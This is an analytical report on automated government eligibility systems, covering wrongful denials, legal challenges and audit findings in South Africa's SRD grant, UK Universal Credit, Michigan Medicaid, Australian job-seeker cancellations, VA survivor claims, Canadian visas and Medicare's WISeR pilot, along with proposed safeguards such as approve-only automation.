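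According to Gilman, the system made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, five times as many as its predecessor. The state demanded repayment with interest, plus a penalty of four times the alleged debt. Some demands reached $187,000, and the state collected from wages, bank accounts and tax refunds. Gilman also says that the data were incomplete and that the computer-generated notices led people to admit to fraud without meaning to.

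The auditor general found errors in 93% of the 22,000 cases reviewed, or about 20,500 false findings. There were 48,000 accusations in total. If the reviewed cases are among them, at least 43% of all the accusations were false, even if every accusation outside the review was correct. The true share is probably higher, but we can't estimate it from the review unless the remaining cases resembled the reviewed ones.

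### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa has gone further than Michigan in relying on outside records, because its software uses them every month to decide who gets the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, which is meant to prevent hunger. The government created the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) administers it. The grant now pays R370 a month to people aged 18 to 59 whose income is R624 or less.

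The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations in court. The High Court's judgment, Twala (2025), describes how the system works and how its parts together exclude evidence.

Since April 2022, people have been able to apply only online, whereas applicants for SASSA's other grants can get help from staff in person. The state argued that anyone could use a smartphone, borrowing one if necessary from a relative or, in rural areas, from their Chief. Judge Leonard Twala rejected this, noting that some eligible people lack a phone, computer skills or a reliable network. The claimants estimate that the rule locks out roughly 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Nobody could check that figure from SASSA's decisions alone, because they don't cover people who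 never manage to apply.

Applicants state on the online form how much money they received in the last month, including gifts and donations, but cannot upload further information. SASSA then checks government databases, such as those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Home Affairs department. Both sides accepted in court that the databases are unreliable because nobody updates them regularly. People stay on a list after they have lost the job or finished the course that put them there. Twala found that SASSA could exclude an applicant because her name was on one of these lists, without verifying why it was there. He called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own data.

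SASSA also obtains information from the applicant's bank. If deposits in a month exceed R624, the system refuses the grant for that month, whatever the money was for. Two lawyers who worked on the case, writing in Daily Maverick, give the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. If the relatives deposit R700 and the applicant pays it all to the undertaker a week later, the applicant is no better off, but the deposits still exceed the limit. Deposits meant for someone who shares the account also count towards the limit. The claimants also alleged that the check counted payments within a household twice.

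When these sources conflicted, the state's rule was that bank data overrode the databases, and applicants could not submit a document that might override both. This was the opposite of Missouri's rule on pay stubs. A single deposit could lead to a refusal even if the tax and unemployment records correctly showed no income.

The applicant could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred any evidence or information she had not provided with the application. The form had no place to explain the funeral money, so she couldn't explain it on appeal either. The state conceded in court that this procedure was too narrow.

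### What the South African figures measure

Between March and April 2022, monthly applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so approvals fell because there were fewer applications, not because of automated refusals.

The April 2022 regulations lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, allowed only online applications and gave the bank check priority. They also widened eligibility by dropping the requirement to be unemployed. The judgment attributes the fall to stricter criteria, but the monthly totals cannot separate the effect of the lower limit from that of the online-only rule. The government raised the limit to R624 in August 2022 after the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court. By March 2023 there were 14 million applications and 8.3 million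 approvals, an approval rate of 59%.

Estimates of wrongful denials are rough. The claimants cited a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit at the University of Cape Town. Officials told the researchers that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Given how often people gain and lose work, the researchers inferred that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. They did not investigate individual refusals, and the estimate predates the 2022 rules. At the appeal hearing, the claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said that according to some sources the databases might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

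Brickhill also said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The failure rate points to a defect in the appeals, but not necessarily to wrong first decisions. A tribunal that may look only at the original information will usually reach the original result, whether or not the applicant qualifies. The success rate would start to measure the quality of the first decisions only if applicants could bring new evidence.

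Outdated details can also prevent payment after an application is approved. The parties agreed that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants did not receive their payment each month. The state partly attributed this to wrong bank details and phone numbers. Twala found that the state had no adequate plan to deal with the problem.

### The judgment and the appeal

On 23 January 2025 Twala declared the central parts of the system unconstitutional. He ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices and struck down the database checks, the bank check and the ban on new evidence. He defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as other regular money to which the person has a legal right. Under these definitions, a funeral collection is neither income nor financial support. But he let the question about gifts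 stay on the form, since SASSA may ask about all money received as long as it then leaves out what doesn't count as either.

A check based on this definition would need more than one month of bank data to show whether a payment is regular. Software could look for deposits that recur over several months, and refer a large one-off deposit to a caseworker or ask the applicant about it. The judgment does not prescribe this design.

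Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but objected that the government had used them to keep eligible people out and save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but budgeted for 10.5 million. Twala also ordered it to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. The state denies that its checks had an improper purpose and says they direct limited funds to the neediest.

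The South African Department of Social Development announced in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* that it would appeal the judgement. Twala granted leave to appeal in March 2025 because the case was complex and serious, according to *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025).

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, argued that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". Brickhill answered that SASSA could keep its online system. The order on applications would add an in-person option for new applicants who couldn't use the website, and existing recipients would not have to reapply.

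Brickhill has the better argument on that part of the order. Staff would have to help a minority of applicants, which takes far less capacity than reviewing 15 million people every month. Van Eeden's point is stronger against the orders on the checks. Twala struck down both the bank check and the database checks without specifying a replacement, and van Eeden said that payments would stop while the department redesigned the programme. But an automated system doesn't have to treat a deposit or an old database entry as conclusive. SASSA could keep approving people automatically when the records raise no problem and ask for an explanation when they do.

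Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. According to Roberts, Van Eeden said SASSA gives the reason for a refusal, the applicant updates the relevant database and the tribunal checks it again. This might work for someone who is still on a student aid list, but not for the funeral collector, whose bank record is accurate and who needs to explain it.

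The judges pressed the state on access, and one asked why people who couldn't afford a cellphone should not get help at SASSA's offices. The state pointed to self-help kiosks there, but Brickhill said SASSA had only piloted them at some offices. The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that people refused by an automated system must receive individual reasons they can understand.

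The National Treasury warned of costs between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp, while Roberts gives R109 billion as the upper figure. Those estimates depend on how far the government would raise the grant and the income limit. They don't measure the cost of letting someone explain a deposit or of correcting an old record. In the High Court, the state had separately estimated that excluding irregular payments from income could add as much as R60 billion a year. Twala considered the state's cost calculations highly speculative.

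The court reserved judgment. It had not ruled when the deputy minister of social development briefed Parliament later in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it proceeds with its plan for a permanent income support policy. The disputed checks may be spreading to other grants. The claimants say in the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has pressed SASSA to introduce similar bank and database checks for grants to children, disabled people and older people.

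## Circumstances the rules do not cover

Software can refuse an eligible applicant even when her records are current and belong to her. If the fault is in the program's rules, another pay stub or a corrected database entry won't fix it.

### From statute to code

Turning a law into software takes several steps, and different people usually handle each one. Policy officials work out what the statute and its regulations require and write it down as business rules, plain instructions such as "count the earnings received in the month". Analysts decide which data each rule uses. "Earnings received" might become the sum an employer reports to the tax office, and "the month" might become the time between two stored dates. Programmers write the conditions and formulas. Testers then run invented cases through the program and compare the results with the answers the policy officials expect.

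Legislators sometimes leave a decision open on purpose. They write that an agency "may" stop a payment and expect an official to weigh the circumstances. A program can't calculate a result from the word "may", so someone has to replace it with a fixed condition, have a caseworker enter an answer, or leave it out. Other terms lose detail when they are turned into data. A statute might define disability over several pages, while the database has one field for it that can be yes, no or blank.

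Testing exposes a mistake only if a tester tries the circumstances that cause it. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and amounts and dates add many more, so testers tend to concentrate on the common cases.

People outside the agency can rarely check how policy choices are turned into code. KFF Health News (2024) reports that American state officials and Deloitte, the consulting firm behind many Medicaid eligibility systems, do this work out of public view. Lawyers, consumer advocates and union workers say that when something goes wrong, it can be difficult to know who is at fault, and that it sometimes takes a lawsuit to find out.

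A complete and truthful application can fail because a rule gives the wrong result in unusual circumstances, because the software doesn't check the ground on which the applicant qualifies, or because the code omits a judgement that the law requires. Courts, journalists and an ombudsman have documented a case of each.

### Two salaries in one assessment period

The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerns four working single mothers in England who received Universal Credit. The DWP calculates this benefit for each monthly "assessment period", the first of which starts on the date of the claim. It takes the claimant's earnings from what her employer reports to the tax authority, HMRC, during that period, and counts them as nil if no report arrives.

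The problem arose when payday fell on a weekend. In the court's example for 2018, a claimant's contract says she is paid on the last day of the month, and one of her assessment periods runs from 31 August to 29 September. Her employer pays her on Friday 31 August. Because 30 September is a Sunday, it pays her next salary on Friday 28 September, so both salaries fall in the same period and the following period has none.

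This doesn't even out, because the benefit doesn't fall by the same share of every pound earned. Claimants who are responsible for a child can earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, before the benefit starts to fall. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2019), the allowance at the time was £192 per assessment period, and the DWP deducted 63% of earnings above it. Claire Woods, one of the four, earned £776 a month.

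| Assessment period | Earnings counted | Earnings above the allowance | Deduction (63%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | £776 | £584 | £367.92 |
| Ordinary month | £776 | £584 | £367.92 |
| **Total for two ordinary months** | **£1,552** | **£1,168** | **£735.84** |
| Month with two salaries | £1,552 | £1,360 | £856.80 |
| Month with no salary | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| **Total for the uneven pair** | **£1,552** | **£1,360** | **£856.80** |

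She earns the same in both pairs of months but loses £120.96 more in the uneven pair. The difference is 63% of the allowance that goes unused in the month without a salary. In the court's example, four assessment periods of 2018 had no salary, so the claimant would have lost about £484. This is consistent with the evidence of Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, who said she lost £500 over a year. By April 2020 the allowance had risen to £292, so each uneven pair cost £183.96.

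Woods's payments also varied widely. In three sample periods she received £64.91, £913.76 and £1,281.19, although a change in her childcare costs accounts for some of the difference. She went to food banks and fell behind with her rent. Later she gave up her plan to become an occupational therapist, because she needed experience in the National Health Service, which paid its staff on the last working day of the month. She worked for a livestock auction and a café instead, because their paydays did not clash with her assessment period.

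The regulations allowed officials to set aside an employer's report if it was late, missing or incorrect. But these employers had reported accurately and on time, so the court held that the exception did not apply. A caseworker who looked at Woods's file would have seen the problem but would have had no power to correct it.

In January 2012 DWP officials told the responsible minister that they were working on "a system of thresholds which would act as a prompt to investigate" changes in earnings beyond a set amount. They wanted to catch people who arranged to be paid low salaries and large bonuses to get more benefit. The same thresholds could have flagged a month with two salaries, but the department never built them.

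### How the court answered the argument from automation

The lower court decided in 2019 that, under the regulations, earnings only had to be "based on" the amounts received, so the DWP could adjust them when a salary belonged to another period. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose reasoned that the regulations also had to cover commissions, bonuses and tradesmen's lump sums, and that Parliament had meant a computer to calculate the award without an official assessing which month each payment belonged to.

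But she found the refusal to make an exception for this one problem irrational, in the legal sense that no reasonable minister could have made that choice. The DWP argued that a large system needs simple rules and that some hard cases are inevitable. Rose accepted this for people whose income is truly irregular, and saw nothing odd in their getting one allowance for a month in which several months' pay arrives. The four women, however, had regular salaries, and anyone could predict from a calendar when the problem would recur.

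The DWP estimated that changing its software would cost at least £7.35 million, and another of its witnesses spoke of hundreds of millions. It said a manual correction would take 1.5 hours per claimant and would last only until she changed jobs. The court thought 85,000 people might be affected. Correcting each case once would take 127,500 hours, or about 80 staff working for a year. The department was right that caseworkers were a poor remedy. A pattern this common and predictable should be handled in the code, and Rose described a suitable rule, under which the program moves the second of two roughly equal payments into the next assessment period if payday coincides with the end of the current one. She observed that the department had amended its regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Meers took the title of his commentary on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*,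 from this remark.

The DWP changed the rules from 16 November 2020 so that officials can allocate two monthly salaries to different assessment periods if this gives a more accurate result (Osborne, *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*). But the change did not settle every earlier case. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a claimant had received an award of £0.00 in each of four periods in 2020. A lower tribunal upheld all four decisions despite the Court of Appeal's earlier ruling. The Upper Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, set the decisions aside as unlawful.

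The new rule also covers only monthly pay. In the Upper Tribunal's *LG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2021), the claimant's employer paid her every 28 days, or 13 times a year. There are only 12 assessment periods in a year, so at least one had to contain two payments. Unlike Woods, she was normally paid at least once in every period, because no period is shorter than 28 days. She therefore used her allowance every month, but her benefit still dropped sharply once a year. Anyone writing an exception for Woods has to decide whether it should include her.

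### Routes to eligibility that the software misses

People can qualify for Medicaid by many routes, including those for children, pregnant women, adults on low incomes and disabled people, and an applicant needs only one. Eligibility software can therefore approve an applicant as soon as she passes one test, but a denial is justified only after she has failed every test. If the software skips a route, or tests it with the wrong information, the resulting denial looks the same as a correct one.

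Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. She had returned to work and was eligible through Freedom to Work, a program for disabled adults with jobs. The state denied her application in September, in a notice that gave incorrect income information and said she was not disabled, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, a July 2026 investigation by KFF Health News. The Deloitte-run system, Bridges, is separate from MiDAS, the state's unemployment system.

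Noon's disability mattered to the income test as well, because Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled people. Suppose that the limit is $1,800 a month and an applicant earns $2,400. Half of her earnings is $1,200, so she qualifies. If the disability field is wrong, the program counts the full $2,400 and refuses her for earning too much. (These amounts are invented.)

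Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of Disability Rights Michigan, thinks Bridges did not identify Noon as disabled even though the state already had the information it needed. Noon also phoned the agency, but said the staff knew nothing about Freedom to Work. Sending her case to a caseworker would not have helped if that person had never heard of the program. The state approved her in January 2026, after months in which she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines.

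A related mistake results in an approval instead of a denial. Michigan's Plan First covers only services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. In September 2024, a lobbyist for mental health providers wrote to the state that Bridges was automatically enrolling people in Plan First who had long received full Medicaid because of a disability. Statistics on denials could miss these people because the agency approved them for a program.

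Michigan changed the software in January 2025 so that it can't approve Plan First until it has evaluated all other options. The state told KFF Health News that this was not a correction of system errors. The change puts the tests in a sensible order, but it can't ensure that each test uses the right facts, and the state refused Noon eight months later.

As a further safeguard, the database could distinguish "not disabled" from "disability not established". The program could then approve anyone who qualifies by another route, but would have to send the case to a caseworker before refusing someone whose disability status nobody had determined. It should do the same if one state record lists a disability and another does not.

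How often this happens in Michigan is unclear. Kolosova's organisation receives perhaps two or three calls a month about Freedom to Work denials, but many people who are refused never call a lawyer. Enrolment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over roughly four years. The state attributes the fall to factors including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other kinds of coverage. It says it knows of no widespread problem with its disability routes, and Deloitte says it found no anomalies that cause routine denials. The error occurred in Noon's case, but the enrolment figures can't show how many other people it affected.

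Evidence from other states is stronger. In 2020, people on Medicaid in Tennessee brought a class action alleging that the state's Deloitte-built system did not reliably test for several disability categories. A federal judge ruled for them in 2024 and found that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. In Texas, about 100,000 eligible people lost coverage through errors in the eligibility system, according to a federal audit quoted by KFF Health News. That figure is not limited to disability cases and includes some women entitled to coverage after giving birth.

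### When "must" became "may"

Australia pays income support to job seekers who complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, people who repeatedly fail to complete these tasks lose one week's payment, then two weeks' payment, and then have their support cancelled. After a cancellation they must wait four weeks and reapply. At the lowest rate of A$715.10 a fortnight, the wait alone costs them A$1,430.

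Before April 2022, the law required cancellation if someone had persistently failed to complete tasks and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when the person had no reasonable excuse. For instance, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

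The software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefit, decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse and entered the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment at once. The officials did not consider the new question either. The Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful and had affected 964 people by the time the employment department, DEWR, paused them in July 2024.

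An official had looked at every one of these cases, so a rule that only required human involvement would have changed nothing. The official needed a second question on the screen, a way to record that the payment should continue, and an instruction to consider whether it should. Nobody made that judgement at the time, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 964 would have kept their payments. Some would probably have lost them lawfully.

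According to DEWR, its policy team assumed that its lawyers understood which steps the software automated. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment, and did not consider its effect on automated cancellations. The department believed that the new wording reflected existing practice, so it did not change its procedures or the program. Quality checks missed the error for more than two years.

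Parliament had foreseen some danger, and the 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to establish a framework of digital protections, covering matters such as natural justice and accessibility. More than three years later, the secretary had not done so. The secretary had delayed the framework to keep it consistent with government-wide work on automated decisions, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted one and revised it later.

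Deloitte completed an outside review in June 2025. It found that the program's logic did not match the policy or the law, and it could give no assurance about the program's decisions. In December, a second report from the Ombudsman covered how to put things right for those affected. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* promised compensation and said that reductions and cancellations would not resume until the department could show that the process complied with the law.

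### Naming cases for a caseworker in advance

Legislators can specify beforehand which cases software may not decide alone, and German law lets taxpayers place their own returns in that category. Under section 155 of the tax code, reproduced in English in LawEuro's *The Fiscal Code of Germany*, revenue offices may assess a return fully automatically only if there is no cause for an official to process it personally. Such a cause exists if the taxpayer enters information in a field provided for the purpose under section 150. The entry itself sends the return to an official, whether or not the software would have flagged the case as unusual.

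The field has been on the income tax and VAT returns since the 2017 tax year. Under the form's instructions, taxpayers use it for facts that go beyond or differ from their other entries. Section 88 also requires revenue offices to select some returns at random, a check that doesn't depend on the taxpayer. Section 85, in LawEuro's translation, requires the offices to ensure that refunds are neither granted nor denied incorrectly, so an office that followed this duty could not treat a wrongful denial as a saving.

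Under rules Finland adopted in 2023, an authority may automate a decision only if the case requires no individual judgement or an official has already exercised that judgement. This makes the authority responsible for sorting its cases before it switches the software on. European data-protection law also gives people certain rights to human intervention in fully automated decisions, but they generally have to invoke those rights themselves, often after a refusal.

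Neither safeguard would have prevented all three failures. The table applies both to the British, American and Australian cases as if the laws had been in force there. It also includes a third option, a trigger based on the result.

| Case | Free-text field | No automation of judgement | Trigger based on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two salaries in one period (UK) | Brings in a caseworker, who had no power to move a salary before November 2020 | No effect, since adding up pay takes no judgement | Flags the sudden fall in benefit |
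| Missed disability route (Michigan) | Helps if the caseworker knows about Freedom to Work | Little effect if the agency has already determined the disability but the program does not use it | Flags a denial that conflicts with a disability record |
| Ignored discretion (Australia) | Lets the job seeker explain, but the official also needs a way to keep the payment going | Prevents cancellation until an official has considered it | Flags every cancellation |

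The Finnish rule depends on someone noticing that a case calls for judgement. DEWR's staff could still have read "may" as a description of existing practice if that rule had applied to them. A lawyer who compared each automated refusal with the wording of the statute would have been more likely to catch the change, especially if the software had to stop running after an amendment until she had finished.

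### What these triggers miss

A free-text field works only for people who know they need it. Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys (2025), who work for the accounting firm PwC, advise German taxpayers in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld* to fill it in if they would otherwise expect an incorrect assessment. They add that taxpayers have a duty to supply the necessary information if they can see that automatic processing would go wrong. A covering letter can be enough, but the authors recommend at least mentioning it in the field. Otherwise the return may count as incomplete, with possible consequences under tax or criminal law.

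This advice is reasonable for a company with a tax department, but a benefit applicant would have to predict how a program she has never seen will treat her wages. No one at the jobcentre warned the women in the British case that their claim date could clash with their payday, and staff told Johnson to complete her application there and then. She would have had no reason to write anything in a box about special circumstances.

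Specific questions would reach more people. "Does your employer pay you early if payday falls on a weekend?" is easy to answer, and the system can act on a yes. A Medicaid applicant could answer "Do you have a disability, even if you are working?" without knowing the name of the program she needs. But an agency can ask such questions only about problems it already knows about, and a long list of questions would make the form harder to complete.

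Some people will use the field without needing it. Suppose the software would get 2% of returns wrong and 10% of taxpayers write something in the field. Even if everyone with a problem is among them, four entries in five are unnecessary. Caseworkers could deal with many of these quickly, since "thank you" or a repeated telephone number needs no investigation, but others will take as long as a real case. It is hard to say whether overuse is a serious problem in practice without figures on how many Germans use the field and how often an entry changes the assessment.

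A fixed list of triggers also can't include a circumstance that nobody has thought of. German law allows for this by stating that a cause for processing by an official exists "in particular" when the taxpayer uses the field, so an official may find other causes. The software can't apply such an open-ended phrase, but it can compare results. If a claimant's benefit falls by more than half while her job and household stay the same, the program can send the case to a caseworker even if the cause is unknown. The benefit fell by 93% between two of Woods's sample awards, from £913.76 to £64.91.

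This trigger has flaws too. It would flag people who had received a genuine bonus and miss those whose benefit had been too low from the start and stayed there. It also would not help a new applicant like Noon, who had no earlier award to compare. For new applicants, an agency could instead escalate a refusal if any record it holds points to a route that the program has rejected or not tested.

A caseworker who corrects such a case may also have found a fault in the program. If she records only "approved after review", the next applicant with the same circumstances will get the same refusal. She needs to record which rule failed, and someone with authority over the code has to read the entries. Kolosova argues that a system shouldn't rely on individual caseworkers to catch its mistakes, and she has been unable to get a meeting with Michigan officials to find out what went wrong in Noon's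 case.

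## Systems that may approve but not refuse

In approve-only automation, the software grants an application that passes every test for a clear case and sends all others to a caseworker. The agency therefore doesn't have to list every unusual circumstance in advance, which nobody can do. Suppose a state handled Carmen Ortiz Bello's SNAP application this way. A payroll database still shows the job she has lost, so the software can't confirm her income. It sends her file to a caseworker, even though no programmer wrote a rule about jobs that have ended. Under other designs, she might get a denial, or a letter that never reaches her.

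The design also protects applicants from gaps in the program. If programmers leave out a rare route to a benefit, such as Michigan's Freedom to Work, the application goes to a caseworker instead of being denied automatically. Automatic approval also saves staff time. If 600 of 1,000 applications are clear and each would take a caseworker half an hour, the agency saves 300 hours.

If a test is too strict, caseworkers receive files they didn't need to see. If it is too loose, the agency pays people who don't qualify without anyone looking at their cases first.

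Barring software from refusing applicants protects them less when there isn't enough money for everyone who qualifies. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software for humanitarian aid that ranks households and builds a review queue but "may not reject anyone on its own". A household near the bottom of the queue can still get nothing if the money runs out first. Nowak trained the software on an invented population and compared its scores with four real household surveys, but neither step shows how applicants would fare in such a queue.

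### Survivor claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died of an injury or illness connected to their service. Its Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) has approved some of these claims automatically for years. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, explains how the software works and what went wrong.

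The software scans documents such as the death certificate and the application, extracts data from them and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets all the rules, the software can write the decision, authorise the payment and send the letter without human involvement. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, it goes to staff in Philadelphia, who gather the evidence. Different employees decide the claim. The employee who implements a decision may not also authorise it, so at least two people handle each claim that staff grant.

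In the PACT Act of 2022, Congress required VA to describe how its modernisation plan would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue making decisions to approve claims. Approve-only automation instead removes staff from approvals and keeps them for refusals. VA's lawyers advised that the principles were aspirational and did not prevent automatic payment of some survivor benefits. The inspectors objected that VA had not disclosed in the plan it sent to Congress that some claims were granted without human involvement.

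### What the inspectors measured

The inspectors examined automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024, about 8,100 of which were within the review's scope. Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more common in claims where the death certificate gave high blood pressure as a cause of death, so the inspectors sampled 80 of these grants and 80 involving other causes. Nine of the 160 grants had an error that affected the payment.

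The first sample came from about 1,000 grants and the second from about 7,500, so an error in the second represents many more mistakes. The inspectors weighted these nine errors accordingly to estimate the totals below.

| | Reported minimum | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants with a wrong payment | 189 (2%) | 418 (5%) | 124 to 713 |
| Amount | $2.7 million | $6.7 million | $1.6 million to $11.8 million |

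The inspectors published the minimum because nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. This minimum is higher than the bottom of the interval because it allows for error in one direction only. "At least 2%" and "at least $2.7 million" are therefore cautious estimates, and the actual figures are probably higher.

VBA complained that the inspectors had not explained how they found that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had never concluded this, and the published weights support them. With those weights, the estimate can be 418 only if there were five errors in the first sample and four in the second. Those error rates, 6% and 5%, are not meaningfully different in samples of this size.

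In some of the faulty grants, the software had approved the benefit for a condition unrelated to military service or had not verified that the claimant was eligible. In others, it set the wrong start date or left out money the surviving spouse should have received for a caregiver. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the inspectors counted underpayments too. An underpayment is in effect a partial refusal, and a ban on automated denials doesn't prevent it.

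The software approved one family's claim two days after it was made, and the family received payments totalling $22,692. The veteran had died of hypertension, and the inspectors said that only a medical opinion could link this to pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. A rule that sent claims to staff whenever the two diagnoses were not identical would have caught this one, but it would also have given staff more work.

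The inspectors also found a legal or procedural defect in at least 8,000 of the decisions or their letters. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 letters omitted findings in the survivor's favour, such as the veteran's qualifying service. These findings bind future decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. Among the less serious defects, about 6,500 internal summary sheets gave information in the wrong order, and at least 7,900 decisions lacked a long explanation that staff also often left out of their own decisions. VA dropped the requirement for this explanation in March 2025, the same month the inspectors first presented their results.

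VBA maintains that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements, and points out that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But one of its analysts had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and the office closed that report within the month without acting on it. The inspectors found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

Nearly all of the decisions had a defect, but the available evidence supported most of the grants. A reader who saw only a headline about millions in improper claims could easily think that most were unsupported.

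The inspectors did not sample the claims that the software sent to staff, so the review can't show how long those survivors waited or how many of them staff wrongly denied. Nieberg mentions that the errors might mean the system also rejects legitimate claims, though investigators found no examples. The software has no power to reject a claim, and the inspectors weren't looking at denials. They also didn't sample grants that staff made, so the review can't show whether the software makes more mistakes than people do.

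### A lighter checklist for automated grants

VBA's quality reviewers use one checklist for claims that staff process and another for automated grants. For staff-processed claims, they check whether the evidence summary is complete, whether staff researched the claim properly and whether the decision was appropriate. For automated grants, they mainly check whether the software extracted data incorrectly, failed to follow its rules or decided the claim wrongly because of a defect. They do not assess the favourable findings, the written explanation or the details of the evidence list, so a letter could pass with all three missing.

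VBA agreed to revise the checklist but insisted that the new version would never match the one for staff. It argued that reviewers of manual claims look for "human variance", the differences between employees' work, and that software that follows fixed requirements has none. The inspectors answered that they weren't asking for identical checklists.

VBA's argument supports checking fewer automated grants, but not checking only part of each one. If the software omits the favourable findings from one letter, it will probably omit them from every letter of that kind, so a reviewer who read a single letter in full could have found a defect that affected thousands.

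On 8 July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General closed two recommendations, one on the checklist and one that VA consult its lawyers about the plan it had sent to Congress. The recommendation to correct the decisions and letters remained open. VBA has been moving to a new platform and set a target of 31 October for those changes.

VA's next tools may be harder to inspect. Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, testified in *VA Disability Benefits* that VA expects generative AI to help with document intake and preliminary decisions on disability claims. Thomas warned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their output. The inspectors could compare the survivor software with written rules, but if a language model approved a claim, they might have no rule to examine.

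### Visitor visas in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets software make only part of the decision on a visitor visa. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software approves the eligibility of routine applications from abroad. An officer then assesses admissibility (whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars the applicant from entering) and makes the final decision. If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer reviews eligibility too, according to a 2023 government statement on openparliament.ca.

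IRCC began with online applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated the models for those two countries and added a third for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note*. Applications that qualify for streamlined processing include those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The system sorts the others by complexity and sends them to officers.

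Using past approvals makes sense for someone who has visited before and left on time, but it can also prolong the effect of an earlier wrongful refusal. Two sisters with the same job and savings might apply in the same week. If an officer wrongly refused one of them five years ago, only the other has a recent approval to qualify her for the faster process.

IRCC (2022) states that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never recommends a refusal. Officers can still learn something from how a file arrives, because they need to know whether the software has already approved eligibility. Seeing that the system classed the file as complex would be a further hint, although neither fact is a reason to refuse.

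The department has published an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian agencies use to judge how much a system could affect people and which precautions it needs. IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023) lists the visitor-visa system at impact level 2 on a scale that runs to 4. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* includes a peer review by the National Research Council, but the review dates from 2018, before the government introduced its directive on automated decisions and four years before the third model. To measure errors, IRCC would need a further check, such as having officers assess a random sample of automatically approved applications without telling them the software's result.

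### Who may refuse in Medicare's pilot

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Doctors can ask for approval before they provide any of 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as spinal injections for back pain. If they don't ask, a reviewer examines the bill before Medicare pays it. Medicare's contractors already reviewed requests for a few services, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). In the pilot, private technology companies use AI to do the reviews.

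CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible. But CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every "non-affirmation", the pilot's term for a refusal. The clinicians work for the same companies, according to a CMS fact sheet. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

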